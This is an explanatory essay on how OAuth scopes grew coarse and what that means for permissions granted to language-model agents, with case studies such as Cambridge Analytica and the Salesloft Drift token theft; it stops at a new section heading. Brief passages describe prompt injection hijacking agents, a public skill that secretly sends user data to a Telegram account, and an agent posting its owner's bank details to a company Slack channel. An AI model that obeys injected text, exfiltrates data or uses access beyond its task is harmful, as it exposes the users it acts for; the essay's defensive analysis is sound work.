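# What OAuth scopes teach about standard permissions for AI agents

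## What is an OAuth scope, and what must a permission vocabulary do?

OAuth is a protocol that lets people give one piece of software limited access to their account at another service without sharing their password. For example, a budgeting tool can use OAuth to request someone's transaction history from their bank. A scope is a short text label, such as `gmail.readonly`, that describes one kind of access the software may have. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published OAuth 2.0 as RFC 6749 in October 2012. Its successor, OAuth 2.1, was still a draft in October 2026. Software agents built on language models now request access in the same way, using scopes that services wrote for a different kind of program.

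Before OAuth, an application that needed a user's data at another service asked for the user's password there and logged in as the user. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form. It got more access than it needed, and the user couldn't limit what it reached or for how long. The user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others. A break-in at any application exposed the password and all the data it protected. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) adds that people reuse passwords, so one leak can also expose their accounts at unrelated services.

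### Four roles and one request

OAuth solves this by giving the application its own credential. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photos stored on a photo-sharing site. She is the resource owner, or simply the user. The printing service is the client, the software requesting access. The photo-sharing site is the resource server, which holds the data and checks each request for it. The authorization server asks for her consent and issues the credential. This server may be the same machine as the resource server or a separate one that the photo site trusts.

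Suppose a program on someone's computer wants to read their Gmail. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* sets out the exchange, which developers call the authorization code flow:

1. The program opens the user's browser at Google's authorization server. The link carries the request: which program is asking (`client_id`), where to send the browser afterwards (`redirect_uri`) and what access it wants (`scope`). For reading mail the scope is `gmail.readonly`, which in full begins with a Google web address. A request can hold several labels. Google's own sample contains `scope=email%20profile`, where `%20` stands for a space.
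2. Google makes sure who the user is and shows a consent screen with the program's name, the services it wants to reach and a summary of the scopes. The user can grant some of them, all of them or none.
3. If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to the program with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
4. The program sends the code directly to Google and receives an access token and a refresh token in return. This detour keeps the access token out of the browser, where other software might see it.
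5. The program calls the Gmail service and puts the access token in the request, after the words `Authorization: Bearer`. Gmail has to check that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the request. Then it returns the mail.

Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, which is a good reason to keep access tokens short-lived. The one in Hardt's sample response lasts an hour. A refresh token lets the client get new access tokens without sending the user back through the consent screen every hour. The new tokens can cover the same scopes or fewer, but never more. Google issues a refresh token to every installed application, and it keeps working until it expires or the user revokes access, so a single approval can last for months.

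The flow also determines when permissions are evaluated. Under the OAuth 2.1 draft by Hardt and his co-authors, the authorization server weighs its policies when it creates a token, and the resource server then only needs to validate that token. Services therefore don't have to consult a central set of policies on each call. Google tells developers that a client can reuse a token for similar operations, so no one reviews each operation unless the service has added its own check.

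### What the label means

In section 3.3 of the OAuth standard, Hardt defines the scope value as a list of case-sensitive strings separated by spaces. The authorization server defines the strings, and each one adds a further range of access. Their order does not matter.

The standard defines little else about scopes. The strings may contain any printable ASCII character except a space, a double quotation mark or a backslash, and the format has no separate field for an amount, a named object or a condition. A bank could invent the scope `pay_plumber_200` without breaking the standard, but software written for any other bank could not interpret it. Because every scope adds access, a user cannot grant "all my mail" and then use a second scope to exclude the doctor's letters. The mail service would have to define a single scope for "all mail except the doctor's letters".

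The OAuth 2.1 draft by Hardt and colleagues states that "OAuth does not define any scope values" and still leaves that job to each authorization server or to extensions. One extension, OpenID Connect, defines a few shared scopes for a user's profile information, including the `email` and `profile` scopes in Google's sample. Even the punctuation varies between services. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, tells developers to separate its scopes with commas.

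Security engineers have long held that software should have only the access its task needs, a principle called least privilege. The OAuth standard recommends this. In Hardt's wording, a client "SHOULD" request the minimal scope necessary, and the server may grant less than the client requests. But a client can choose only from the scopes the server has defined, and the narrowest one that covers its task can still allow much more than the task needs.

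### Logging in, delegating and setting rules

People often run together three things that OAuth keeps apart, or at least tries to.

Authentication establishes who someone is, which OAuth does not do. The authorization server has to authenticate the user during the flow, but the protocol doesn't specify how. To log people in with OAuth, an application needs something like OpenID Connect on top.

OAuth handles delegation, in which a user lends a client part of the user's own authority. This differs from access rules, which an administrator sets in advance for everybody, whatever the task. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a spending cap. Suppose a company forbids its agents to spend more than $500 in one transaction, and a user tells an agent to pay $100. A payment of $499 would be within the cap but still unacceptable, because the user never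 asked for it. An administrator's rule can also block access that a user would allow. Google's authorization server returns an error named `admin_policy_enforced` when an organisation's administrator has barred a scope, even if the user is willing to grant it.

An agent's payment should pass all of these checks. Scopes are part of the delegation check, and even a sensible cap set by an administrator doesn't remove the need to know what the user delegated.

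### Why an agent is an unusual client

An agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools on someone's behalf. It can be an OAuth client, because Hardt defines a client as an application that makes requests for the resource owner with the owner's authorization, and explicitly assumes nothing about how the application works inside. Agents have therefore become OAuth clients, many of them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects agents to tools.

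When the printing service's developers write the code, they know it will make calls to list the photos and fetch the chosen ones. If the scope allows more than that, the extra access normally goes unused. An agent works out which calls to make only as it does the task. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes a user named Alice who on Monday asks her assistant to plan a picnic for Saturday. The assistant reads her calendar, checks the forecast and compares parks. On Tuesday it finds that it needs `parks.book`, a permission that neither of them had reason to think of on Monday. The alternative would have been to ask at the start for every permission a picnic might require.

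An agent also reads text written by strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant to hijack it, an attack known as prompt injection. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat the agent as untrusted and want the servers to do the checking. Their reasoning implies that a broad scope is riskier in an agent than in a program with fixed calls, where unused access is mostly a worry if someone steals the token or the developer turns out to be dishonest. If an agent reads email, anyone who can send the user a message may be able to exploit the agent's unused access.

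### The plumber's invoice

A user might tell an agent, "Find the plumber's invoice in my email and pay it, up to $200." Most people giving this ordinary instruction would know exactly what they meant.

For the mail half, the natural Gmail scope is `gmail.readonly`, which Google describes as "View your email messages and settings." A narrower scope, `gmail.metadata`, shows headers and labels but not the body, so the agent could find the plumber's email and still not know what the plumber asked for. Some scopes for Gmail add-ons apply only while the add-on is running, which limits how long access lasts. None of these scopes specifies a particular message.

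Payment scopes are no more specific. Truss Payments' *OAuth Scopes* lists `payment_intent.outbound:write`, which gives write access to bills. Paysera's *Available Scopes* lists `outgoing_payments`. Coinbase has `wallet:transactions:send`, described as "Send bitcoin or ethereum".

| | What the errand needs | What such scopes grant |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | The plumber's invoice | All messages, and the mail settings |
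| Payee | The plumber | Any payee the service can reach |
| Amount | The invoice total, if it is $200 or less | Any amount the service itself permits |
| Number of payments | One | As many as the client makes while the grant lasts |

At least one service, Coinbase, has tried to limit the amount an application can send. According to its older documentation, an application requesting the send permission also had to state a spending limit. For new applications the limit was $1.00 per user, and users could change it on the consent page. The application sent the limit in a separate part of the request because the scope could not include an amount. Coinbase's current page on scopes does not mention the limit.

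Even a perfect spending limit would not capture the user's instruction. The $200 is a ceiling, so if the invoice comes to $140, a payment of $200 is wrong, and the user may not know the correct amount when approving the request. Sharma and colleagues call the kind of action the *operator* (here, a payment) and its particulars the *operands* (here, $140 and the plumber). They argue that OAuth scopes govern only operators. Finer labels would not fix this, because an operand may depend on information that one service has not yet sent to another. Their example is an instruction to transfer a quarter of a Citi balance to Chase, which no label written in advance could express.

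If an agent has permission to read only one email, that email still has to be found. Either the mail service runs the search and hands over a single result, or the agent looks through a good part of the mailbox. Whichever one searches also decides which email counts as the plumber's invoice, and it could pick a forgery. A forged invoice for $195, with the forger's bank details on it, would satisfy the limits on the amount and number of payments. The permission therefore has to identify the payee by something more reliable than what is written in the email.

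### Three tests

A permission vocabulary is the set of terms in which software requests permissions, people see them, and servers grant and enforce them. The same terms therefore have to work for developers, for servers that accept or refuse calls, and for people who just want to finish a task, such as paying a plumber. Three tests show where a vocabulary falls short.

A permission vocabulary is *expressive* if it can state exactly the actions, objects, amounts and conditions that the user allows. The scope `wallet:transactions:send` states only an action. Chen and colleagues describe the standard scope mechanism as binary: the client has the permission or lacks it, and the grant cannot limit frequency, amount or time of day.

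A vocabulary is *understandable* if the person approving can correctly predict what a permission will and will not allow. Plain English is not enough for this. A user who reads "View your email messages and settings" with a plumber's bill in mind may not consider that the same mailbox holds medical results and password-reset links. Scope names can also mislead. Google's `gmail.modify` covers reading and sending mail, which its name hardly suggests, but only developers have to deal with the name. Users see Google's description on the consent screen.

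*Portable* means that a term has the same meaning at services run by different organisations. Coinbase's `wallet:transactions:transfer` allows transfers only between two accounts that both belong to the user, whereas a transfer permission at the bank that Sharma and colleagues imagine allows a payment to Bob. Gmail's `gmail.modify` includes permission to read, but Coinbase specifies that `wallet:watchlist:update` does not include the matching read scope. A developer who connects a program to a single service can look up these meanings once. The agent with the plumber's invoice must use a mail provider and a payment service that share no definitions, and the figure that should limit the payment is in a message that the payment service has never received.

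## How did OAuth scopes become too coarse?

In 2010 OAuth's designers argued over whether to give scopes a common meaning, and they eventually let each service define its own. Services could define narrow scopes like `read_one_message` as freely as broad ones like `mail`, so that decision didn't make scopes broad. Several of the largest services started with scopes closer to `mail`, mostly because of how companies build their interfaces and keep them working.

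### An undefined string

The scope parameter came from WRAP, a forerunner of OAuth 2.0. In an April 2010 email, Hardt recalled that people writing libraries and authorization servers had asked for it. Services were already sending a similar parameter, and it seemed wasteful for each to invent its own name.

Eran Hammer-Lahav, then the editor of the OAuth specification, thought an undefined scope parameter would do more harm than good. He argued that developers would expect a value to work at several services when it wouldn't. Nobody had settled whether a scope should cover the resources, the type of access, its duration or the right to pass it on. Hardt replied that developers already had to cope with different identifiers, addresses and APIs at every service, so different scopes would seem natural. He compared scope to the subject line of an email, which has a fixed place in the message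 but no prescribed content.

A few days later Hammer-Lahav (2010) gave a real example from their own service, where a request needed to include a list of resources, a permission (read, change, add or delete) and a lifetime for the token. The proposed definition included no method for encoding all this in a scope, so every server developer would have to make one up. Hammer-Lahav suggested using a list of web addresses or named groups of resources instead. A participant signing as johnk (2010) objected that clients would still need each service's documentation to know what to do with such a list.

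On 30 April Hammer-Lahav gave the working group three options for the scope parameter: leave the structure of its value undefined, drop the parameter, or define the value as a list of strings separated by spaces. Hammer-Lahav noted that an undefined value would be impossible to standardise once services had deployed it. The standard uses the third option, which specifies how to separate the strings but not what the strings should be.

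In June another participant asked whether the group should standardise some scope values too. Hardt said no, at least for the time being, because services would feel obliged to pick a standard value that was close to what they meant but not exact. By then Hammer-Lahav (2010), in *Scope*, had come round to keeping the parameter "underspecified enough" to fit vendors' existing habits. In the same thread Blaine Cook, one of OAuth's original designers, complained that a shared parameter without shared values gave only "the illusion of interoperability". Justin Hart (2010) of the photo site Photobucket expected every server's needs to diverge, making it very hard to agree on anything more ambitious.

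Hardt was right to worry that a standard term that means almost the right thing can mislead people more than an unfamiliar one. Hammer-Lahav's warning has also held up, since the OAuth 2.1 draft still leaves the values to each service. The participants discussed how to leave room for standard values, and Hardt (2010), in *Scope*, wanted to reserve a format for them. In the finished standard, Hardt acknowledged that the framework would probably produce many implementations that could not work together, and that later profiles and extensions would have to fix this.

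### Why services chose broad labels

Engineers tend to name scopes after the parts of an API. *OAuth 2 Scope Design Discussion*, a set of notes from the Internet Identity Workshop, describes public scopes as essentially part of the API. If the API has a section for repositories, it gets a scope for repositories. But users think of purposes, such as "tell me when the tests fail", and these rarely match the sections of an API.

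Some engineers didn't expect users to see scopes. In *Possible alternative resolution to issue 26* (2011), Phil Hunt described most scopes as simple roles, such as "readProfile", and wanted the service to explain their meaning in the consent dialog. A clear explanation can help users understand a scope, but it can't narrow one that covers every repository.

Developers also have a reason to ask for too much, because an application gets an error when it lacks a permission but works normally with permissions it never uses. Review Board's *Support GitHub fine-grained PATs*, a change to a code-review tool, records that the tool had been requesting GitHub's `user` and `admin:repo_hook` scopes and needed neither.

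Sometimes a platform gives developers little choice but to request a permission from every user when only some need it. Polar's *Reducing required permissions of our main GitHub App* describes a feature that gave paying subscribers access to private repositories and required GitHub's "administration" permission. Polar wanted to request this permission only from users who turned the feature on, but GitHub Apps have a fixed set of permissions. Polar therefore added it to the main app and only later moved the feature into a separate app.

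Fine distinctions also take the service time and money, because someone has to decide which permission each API call needs, then write and maintain the check. When GitHub (2022) launched its narrower tokens, they did not work with some API calls or with GraphQL, an interface that lets a single query fetch many kinds of data. Developers who needed those calls or GraphQL had to keep using the broad credentials.

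Then there is compatibility, which I suspect does most to keep a broad scope alive once it exists.

Once thousands of applications rely on a scope, the service can't remove permissions from it without breaking some of those applications. It can add a narrower scope, but applications don't have to switch to it.

New features can even cause problems for developers who switched to narrow tokens. In March 2025, GitHub began requiring a new permission, `models:read`, for its AI model playground (GitHub, 2025). Narrow tokens without that permission stopped working there, while the old broad tokens kept working.

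### GitHub's `repo`

GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* still lists `repo`, which gives full read and write access to the user's public and private repositories. That includes the code, the list of collaborators, invitations and webhooks (automatic messages to other systems when something happens in a repository). The scope also lets an application manage some of an organisation's resources, including its projects and team memberships. A tool that only needs to read the code in one private repository must request all of this access, because none of GitHub's 34 OAuth scopes gives read-only access to private code.

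GitHub did add some narrower scopes, such as `repo:status`, which lets a testing service report whether a change passed without giving it access to the code. But the larger fix came from outside the scope system. GitHub Apps, a newer kind of integration, use finer permissions, and in October 2022 GitHub offered the same permissions for personal access tokens, the credentials that developers create for their own scripts. Developers could choose from over 50 permissions, most of which could be set to no access, read, or read and write. The new tokens expire, and the developer chooses which repositories they can reach. A developer can now limit a token to reading the issues in one repository, with no access to the code.

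In 2026 GitHub's API documentation listed 55 permissions for GitHub Apps, and the list keeps growing with the product. *Fine-grained repository permissions*, a developer's list from September 2026, has 36 for repositories alone, including separate entries for the tasks, secrets and variables of GitHub's coding agents.

GitHub has had to split even its fine-grained permissions. "Administration" covered creating repositories, deleting them and changing their settings, so an app that only needed to create repositories could also delete them. GitHub's guide to choosing permissions now lists a separate "Repository creation" permission. OAuth apps can still use the old `repo` scope, although GitHub encourages developers to build a GitHub App instead.

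### Gmail, Slack and Microsoft Graph

Gmail's broadest scope, `https://mail.google.com/`, lets a program read, send and permanently delete all of a user's mail. Google has added narrower scopes, and the Gmail API now has more than a dozen scopes in total. One of them, `gmail.send`, lets a program send mail but not read it.

Google also began to vet developers. Since 2019, applications that request scopes Google calls restricted have had to pass a review, and those that handle the data on their own servers generally need an outside security assessment too. Google initially estimated that an assessment would cost $15,000 to $75,000 or more. The restricted scopes include both `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.metadata`, so a developer who gives up access to the text of messages still has to pass the review. Reviewing the developer also can't determine whether a particular task requires access to the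 whole mailbox.

Slack used to have a single `bot` scope that covered abilities such as posting messages, reading conversations the bot had joined and looking up workspace members. In 2020 Slack introduced separate scopes for bots, so one that only posts can ask for `chat:write`. Reading messages can require four scopes, because Slack distinguishes public channels, private channels, direct messages and group direct messages. Developers of older apps had to choose new scopes and get workspaces to approve them. Slack kept the old kind of app running for years.

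Microsoft Graph is one API for Outlook, Teams, OneDrive and much else, and it has several hundred permissions. One of the broadest, `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, lets an application read and change an organisation's users and groups. Most names follow a pattern of resource, operation and sometimes a limit, as in `Files.Read.All`. The pattern helps developers, but they can't always tell from the name alone how much access a permission grants. `Mail.Read` covers one user's mail when an application acts for that user, but by default it covers every mailbox in the organisation when the application acts on its own. `Sites.Selected` works differently, giving access to no site until an administrator assigns particular ones.

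### Counting the labels

Suppose a small office service stores eight types of object: messages, contacts, events, files, tasks, notes, invoices and payments. It uses Hammer-Lahav's four actions: read, change, add and delete. Users can limit access to their own objects, their team's or the whole organisation's, and can make it last an hour, a day or until they revoke it. The service also offers five spending limits for adding a payment.

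| What the labels distinguish | Calculation | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Object type and action | 8 × 4 | 32 |
| Whose objects, as well | 32 × 3 | 96 |
| How long access lasts, as well | 96 × 3 | 288 |
| Five limits for adding a payment | 288 − 9 + (9 × 5) | 324 |

The first row has about as many labels as GitHub has scopes (34). The last row has nearly ten times as many, but still no label is specific enough to identify a single message or payee.

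No user would see all 324 at once. An agent preparing for a meeting might need five labels, to read events, messages, contacts and files and to add a note. That list is manageable, but the user has to notice that one label applies to the whole team's files and another lasts until revoked. An application that wanted everything would need 32 labels, one for each pair of object type and action in its broadest version. That many make a poor consent screen, and a service will be tempted to bundle them into one scope called `office`, which would again be too coarse.

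The number of terms multiplies because each one combines every choice. If users could pick each choice separately, the same service would need only 8 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 23 terms. Hardt suggested something like this in *semantics of scope parameter* in 2010. A service could let some scopes restrict others, so that a request combined resources such as PHOTOS and PROFILE with a type of access such as READ or WRITE. In the final standard, scopes could still only add access, not restrict other scopes.

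In Hardt's version, a request for `PHOTOS PROFILE READ WRITE` doesn't show which access goes with which resource, so a client couldn't ask to read the photos and change only the profile. GitHub's newer system avoids this by pairing each permission with its own level and listing the repositories separately. For example, a token can have write access to issues and read access to code in one named repository. With plain labels, covering ten permissions across 500 repositories would take 5,000 labels, one for each combination.

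Amounts raise the same difficulty. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) describes a hypothetical support agent that should issue only small refunds but holds `billing:write`, the only billing scope available, so it can also refund a $10,000 order. A scope such as `billing.refund.issue_under_50_usd` would describe the job better, but Auth0 advises against putting such limits into scopes because there would be too many of them. It recommends checking the amount against a policy when the agent makes the call. Auth0 sells authorization software, so it has an interest in that answer, but the number of scopes would grow quickly if each action needed a separate one for every limit.

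### What splitting fixes

A scope is worth splitting when people commonly need one part without the other, such as reading without writing, or posting messages to a channel without reading it. A narrow token limits what a thief can do after stealing it, and what a stranger can do after hijacking an agent through an email. Users get this protection even if they don't study the scope labels, as long as the client requests the narrow scopes.

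But a narrower scope still describes a category of access. `mail.read` looks the same whether an agent is summarising a mailbox or copying all of it, as Hardt points out in *Software Is Changing*, on the website for AAuth, a newer protocol for agents. Splitting `mail.read` into narrower scopes would limit how much mail the agent could copy, but not what it did with the mail it could still read. A fixed list of scopes also can't anticipate every errand like the plumber's invoice.

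Splitting scopes can also make permissions less portable. Slack divides read access by type of conversation, GitHub by feature, and Microsoft partly by whose data it is. Each choice suits the company's own product, and a developer who has learned one still has to learn the others.

An agent may have to do that learning in the middle of a task. In *Review of draft-rosenberg-oauth-aauth-00*, posted to the OAuth working group's mailing list, White (2025) argued that services should publish plain-language descriptions of their scopes, which a language model could use to work out which scopes to request and which users could read too. Nick Watson of Google asked what these would add, since an existing standard already lets services describe their APIs in plain language. An API description may well be enough for an agent to find the right call, but the agent and the user won't necessarily learn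 from it what else the matching scope allows.

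## How did applications end up with more access than they needed?

Even when a service offers narrow scopes, applications can be overprivileged, meaning they hold more access than their task needs. Developers request permissions their software never uses. People stop using an application, but its access continues. Services add new features that fall under old permissions. Users approve several small requests without looking at the total. None of this requires deception, but criminals also trick people into approving malicious applications. *Clicking 'Allow' on a Google and Microsoft permission screens* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the FBI warned about this in September 2026.

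### Permissions that software never uses

The best-known measurement comes from early Android phones, where users had to accept all the permissions an app declared or cancel the installation. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that identified the system functions an app's code called and compared the permissions those calls needed with the ones the app requested. Android's documentation gave permission requirements for only 78 functions, so the researchers had to test the system themselves, and they found 1,259 functions with such requirements.

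They ran the tool on 940 apps, most of them popular, downloaded in October 2010. About a third requested at least one permission they didn't need. Of those, 56% had one extra permission, and only 6% had more than four.

Much of the over-requesting looked like confusion. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which already had it. But Android also gave developers a reason to request permissions before they needed them, because an app wouldn't update automatically if its new version requested more. Felt and colleagues didn't measure how many developers requested extra permissions on purpose. Their method also can't detect an app that uses a permission for something the user wouldn't want, such as reading the user's contacts in order to sell them.

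On Samsung's SmartThings, a platform for connecting locks, lights and other household devices, excess access came more from the platform's design than from app developers. In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, Fernandes, Jung and Prakash (2016) analysed the source code of 499 apps from the platform's store. SmartThings bundled commands into "capabilities", so an app that only locked the door also got the command to unlock it. This gave 276 apps (55%) commands or data they didn't use. An app also got every capability of any device the user picked for it, which gave at least 213 apps (43%) capabilities they didn't use. The researchers built a battery monitor that requested access only to battery levels. When the user included a smart lock among the devices to monitor, the app could read new door codes and text them to an attacker.

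The extra access was also becoming hard to take away. Fernandes and colleagues found 68 apps that already used capabilities they had never requested, including a wake-up app that changed the colour of the lights.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms*, studied Slack and Microsoft Teams. They couldn't inspect the apps' code, which runs on the developers' servers, so they collected the declared permissions of 2,460 Slack apps and 1,304 Teams apps and tried out attacks in private workspaces. In one attack, a malicious app posts a message as the user, and another app acts on it, for example by merging code into a repository. Among the Slack apps, 563 (23%) requested the permissions needed to do this, and 1,493 (61%) were potential victims, as were 427 of the Teams apps (33%). These figures are based on what the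 permissions would allow, so they don't show how many apps needed those permissions or whether anyone had carried out such an attack.

Those studies describe platforms as they were years ago. More recently, Li, Tian and Jin (2026), in *OAuthHub*, examined 62 apps from Google's Workspace marketplace and judged that 50 of them (81%) requested more data than they needed. The sample was small, and the researchers inferred each app's needs from its description. The 81% also isn't comparable with Android's one third, because Li, Tian and Jin define "need" more strictly. They would count an app that reads a whole mailbox to find flight confirmations as requesting too much, but Felt and colleagues would not have, because the app's code does use the permission.

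Language models now make some of these choices. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents often left out permissions a task needed and included others it didn't need.

Many agents also use skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions and scripts. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that earlier studies could compare what software requested with what it did, but skills largely lack a vocabulary for such requests. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared skills with the user's task, and found that 6,590 of 68,312 public skills (about 10%) took actions the task didn't authorise or require. One skill for graphing someone's hours of focused work also told the agent to send the report and details of the user's computer to an outside Telegram account.

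Many MCP servers have a more basic problem than broad scopes. They require no authentication, so anyone who can connect can use every tool, however narrow the scopes are. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers. About 41% offered their tools without authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the unauthenticated servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal business records. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth.

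Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, examined the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system functions, such as starting other programs. Many of these applications may need those functions. None of these three studies measured how far the scopes of MCP servers exceed what their users' tasks need.

### Access that outlives its use

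Most applications don't need the months of access that a refresh token can give them. Li, Tian and Jin found that 7 of their 62 apps needed data only once, during setup, and 36 needed it only when the user did something. The other 19 needed it on a schedule. So the developers of 43 apps didn't need to reach users' data while the users were away, but the tokens allowed it.

According to the same study, most providers withdraw access only if the app hasn't accessed the user's data for six months, and a few never do. Because this limit depends on the app's activity, an app that checks a mailbox every night will keep its access indefinitely, even if its user forgot about it years ago.

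Users can revoke access, but they have to remember each grant and find the right settings page at each service. Material Security (2026), which sells security software for cloud workspaces, analysed 22,332 applications connected through OAuth. It reported that 91% of the AI and automation apps had appeared in the previous 16 months, and that nearly half had been dormant for at least 90 days. The company benefits from alarm about unused apps, but the pattern is believable because people try a lot of new tools and don't revoke their access afterwards.

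Researchers have paid little attention to helping users cut back access they have already granted. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems on agent permissions, and few of them let users edit or revoke permissions they granted earlier. But most of the five commercial agents in the survey gave users continuing control.

### Permissions that grow

A service can also widen a permission after the user has granted it, as GitHub did when it let developers' old broad tokens work in its AI model playground.

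Google Play made a similar change to Android permissions in 2014. It sorted permissions into groups, and if a user had accepted one permission in a group, an automatic update could add others from that group without asking. For example, an app that could read text messages could gain the ability to send them. This weakened developers' incentive to request permissions early, which Felt and colleagues had described, but it did so by letting an app's access grow without the user noticing.

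In SmartThings, an app could end up with more access than it needed even if the app itself didn't change. Its access to a lock depended on what the lock's software supported, so a new feature in that software could extend the access of every app connected to the lock. The user's original approval would look the same as before.

### Small approvals that add up

Google lets web applications ask for access only when they need it, which is usually good practice. It also lets them combine each newly approved scope with the earlier ones in a single token. MCP clients are likewise supposed to keep the scopes they have when they ask for more. The client can therefore accumulate many scopes even though the user decides only about the latest addition each time.

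Approvals can also accumulate across companies. A Slack app may ask for permissions at installation, then ask individual users to let it act in their name, and then to connect to their Google accounts. Chen, Gao and colleagues note that uninstalling the app ends its access to Slack, but nothing guarantees that it disconnects from the other services. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more scopes for new features but keep the scopes for features they have dropped. It doesn't estimate how common this is.

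In *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, Heaton (2026) retells the story of Shane Mac, a software executive who set up an agent to report each month on his personal bank accounts. Mac gave it read-only access and told it to report only to a private group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses to an "Exec-team" channel in his company's Slack. Mac had connected Slack to another of his agents, and all his agents shared their connections. The agent chose the wrong channel, but it could do so only because it had access to both his bank accounts and Slack, each of which had been reasonable to approve. A more precise banking scope wouldn't have prevented this, since the agent was supposed to read the balance.

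### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Until 2014, Facebook users could give an app access to their friends' information as well as their own. The `friends_likes` permission, for example, covered the pages a user's friends had liked. The friends did not see the app's request, and they could limit what other people's apps collected about them only if they found the right setting.

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, used these permissions in a personality-quiz app. Facebook said about 270,000 people installed the app, and later estimated that it may have exposed the data of up to 87 million people, or roughly 320 per installation. Kogan broke Facebook's rules for developers by passing data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and its parent company.

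In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would remove the friend permissions and review apps that requested more than basic data. Kogan applied in May for additional permissions for his app under the new system, and Facebook refused. But existing apps had a year to adapt, so his app kept its old access to friends' data until spring 2015.

The Guardian reported the transfer to Cambridge Analytica in December 2015. Facebook then banned the app and asked Kogan and the companies to certify that they had deleted the data. It didn't notify the people affected until 2018, after newspapers reported that copies still existed.

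The friend permissions let Kogan collect data on far more people than took his quiz. Without them, he would have had data on a few hundred thousand people who had at least agreed to something. The one-year grace period let the collection continue after Facebook had recognised the problem. But narrower permissions wouldn't have stopped Kogan from passing on the quiz-takers' own data, and revoking a token doesn't delete copies. Those parts of the harm came from a broken promise and from Facebook's reliance on written assurances that the data was gone.

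### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, sold by a firm named Salesloft. Many customers had used OAuth to connect it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. The theft in 2025 went roughly as follows:

1. Between March and June, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform. They stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to other services, according to a client alert from a law firm, McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The haul included refresh tokens, reports Paganini (2025), in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*.
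2. From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export customers' Salesforce data, including user, account, sales and support-case records. They then searched it for passwords and keys to cloud services, as CyberInsider reports.
3. On 9 August they also read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift's email feature, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*.
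4. On 20 August Salesloft announced a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that the announcement didn't say anyone had stolen them.
5. On 26 August Google publicly described the data theft. The attacks affected up to 700 Salesloft customers, by the count in CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*.

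Salesforce's own software had no flaw that the attackers needed. It received valid tokens and answered the queries.

Broad access made each theft worse. A website chatbot plausibly needs to look up a visitor's account and record a sales lead, but it's harder to see why it would need to export support cases in bulk. Long-lived credentials also made the thefts worse, because access the intruders stole by June still worked in August.

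Scopes had nothing to do with the break-in itself or with the number of victims, which depended on one company holding tokens for hundreds of others. Customers had also stored passwords and cloud keys in their Salesforce records, so an intruder with permission only to read the records could find a way into other systems. A narrower scope might have kept the attackers away from some of those records, but it wouldn't have protected any secrets in the records Drift needed.

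### Do expiry and review help?

Expiry helps with abandoned applications, but it would have done little in either of these cases. Kogan's app could copy people's data as soon as they took the quiz. Drift was in active use, so a rule against unused grants would not have revoked its tokens. Making every refresh token expire after a fixed period might have cut off the attackers, but hundreds of companies would have had to reconnect a working product every few weeks.

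Even a simple expiry rule can fail. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook said it would cut off an app's access to a user's data if the user hadn't used the app for 90 days. In July 2020 it disclosed that about 5,000 developers had continued to receive data about inactive users. In one example it gave, someone used a fitness app to invite friends to a workout, and Facebook failed to notice that some of those friends had stopped using the app long before.

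Since 2020, Android has automatically removed an app's access to things like location and contacts if the user hasn't opened the app for a few months. This is better than the six-month rule at most OAuth providers because it depends on the user's activity, so an app can't keep its access by running in the background. But the typical overprivileged app in the 2011 study had one permission too many, and Android won't remove that permission if the user opens the app every day.

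Platform review has a mixed record. Facebook's reviewers made the right decision about Kogan's app, but it had no effect because existing apps were exempt. Slack and Microsoft check whether an app's permissions match its stated purpose before listing it in their directories, but they don't receive the code, and Chen, Gao and colleagues point out that a developer can change what the app does at any time. Reviewers also couldn't have predicted the theft from Salesloft. And if a mail service offers only one scope for reading messages, a reviewer must either reject a travel app that requests it or let the app read every message.

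Two of the 2026 studies tested ways to limit skills and apps to what their tasks require. Wu and colleagues rewrote skills so that risky actions ran only when the user's request called for them. This cut unneeded actions by 88.56%, and the skills still completed all the legitimate tasks in the evaluation. Li, Tian and Jin put a filter on the user's device that fetches data from Google and passes on only the part the app has declared it needs. They estimate that fewer than 3% of the apps they investigated couldn't work this way, mainly because those apps have to respond to other people while the user is offline. The filter requires the developer's cooperation, though not Google's, and a developer who makes money from the extra data has little reason to install it.

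## Why did consent screens protect users so poorly?

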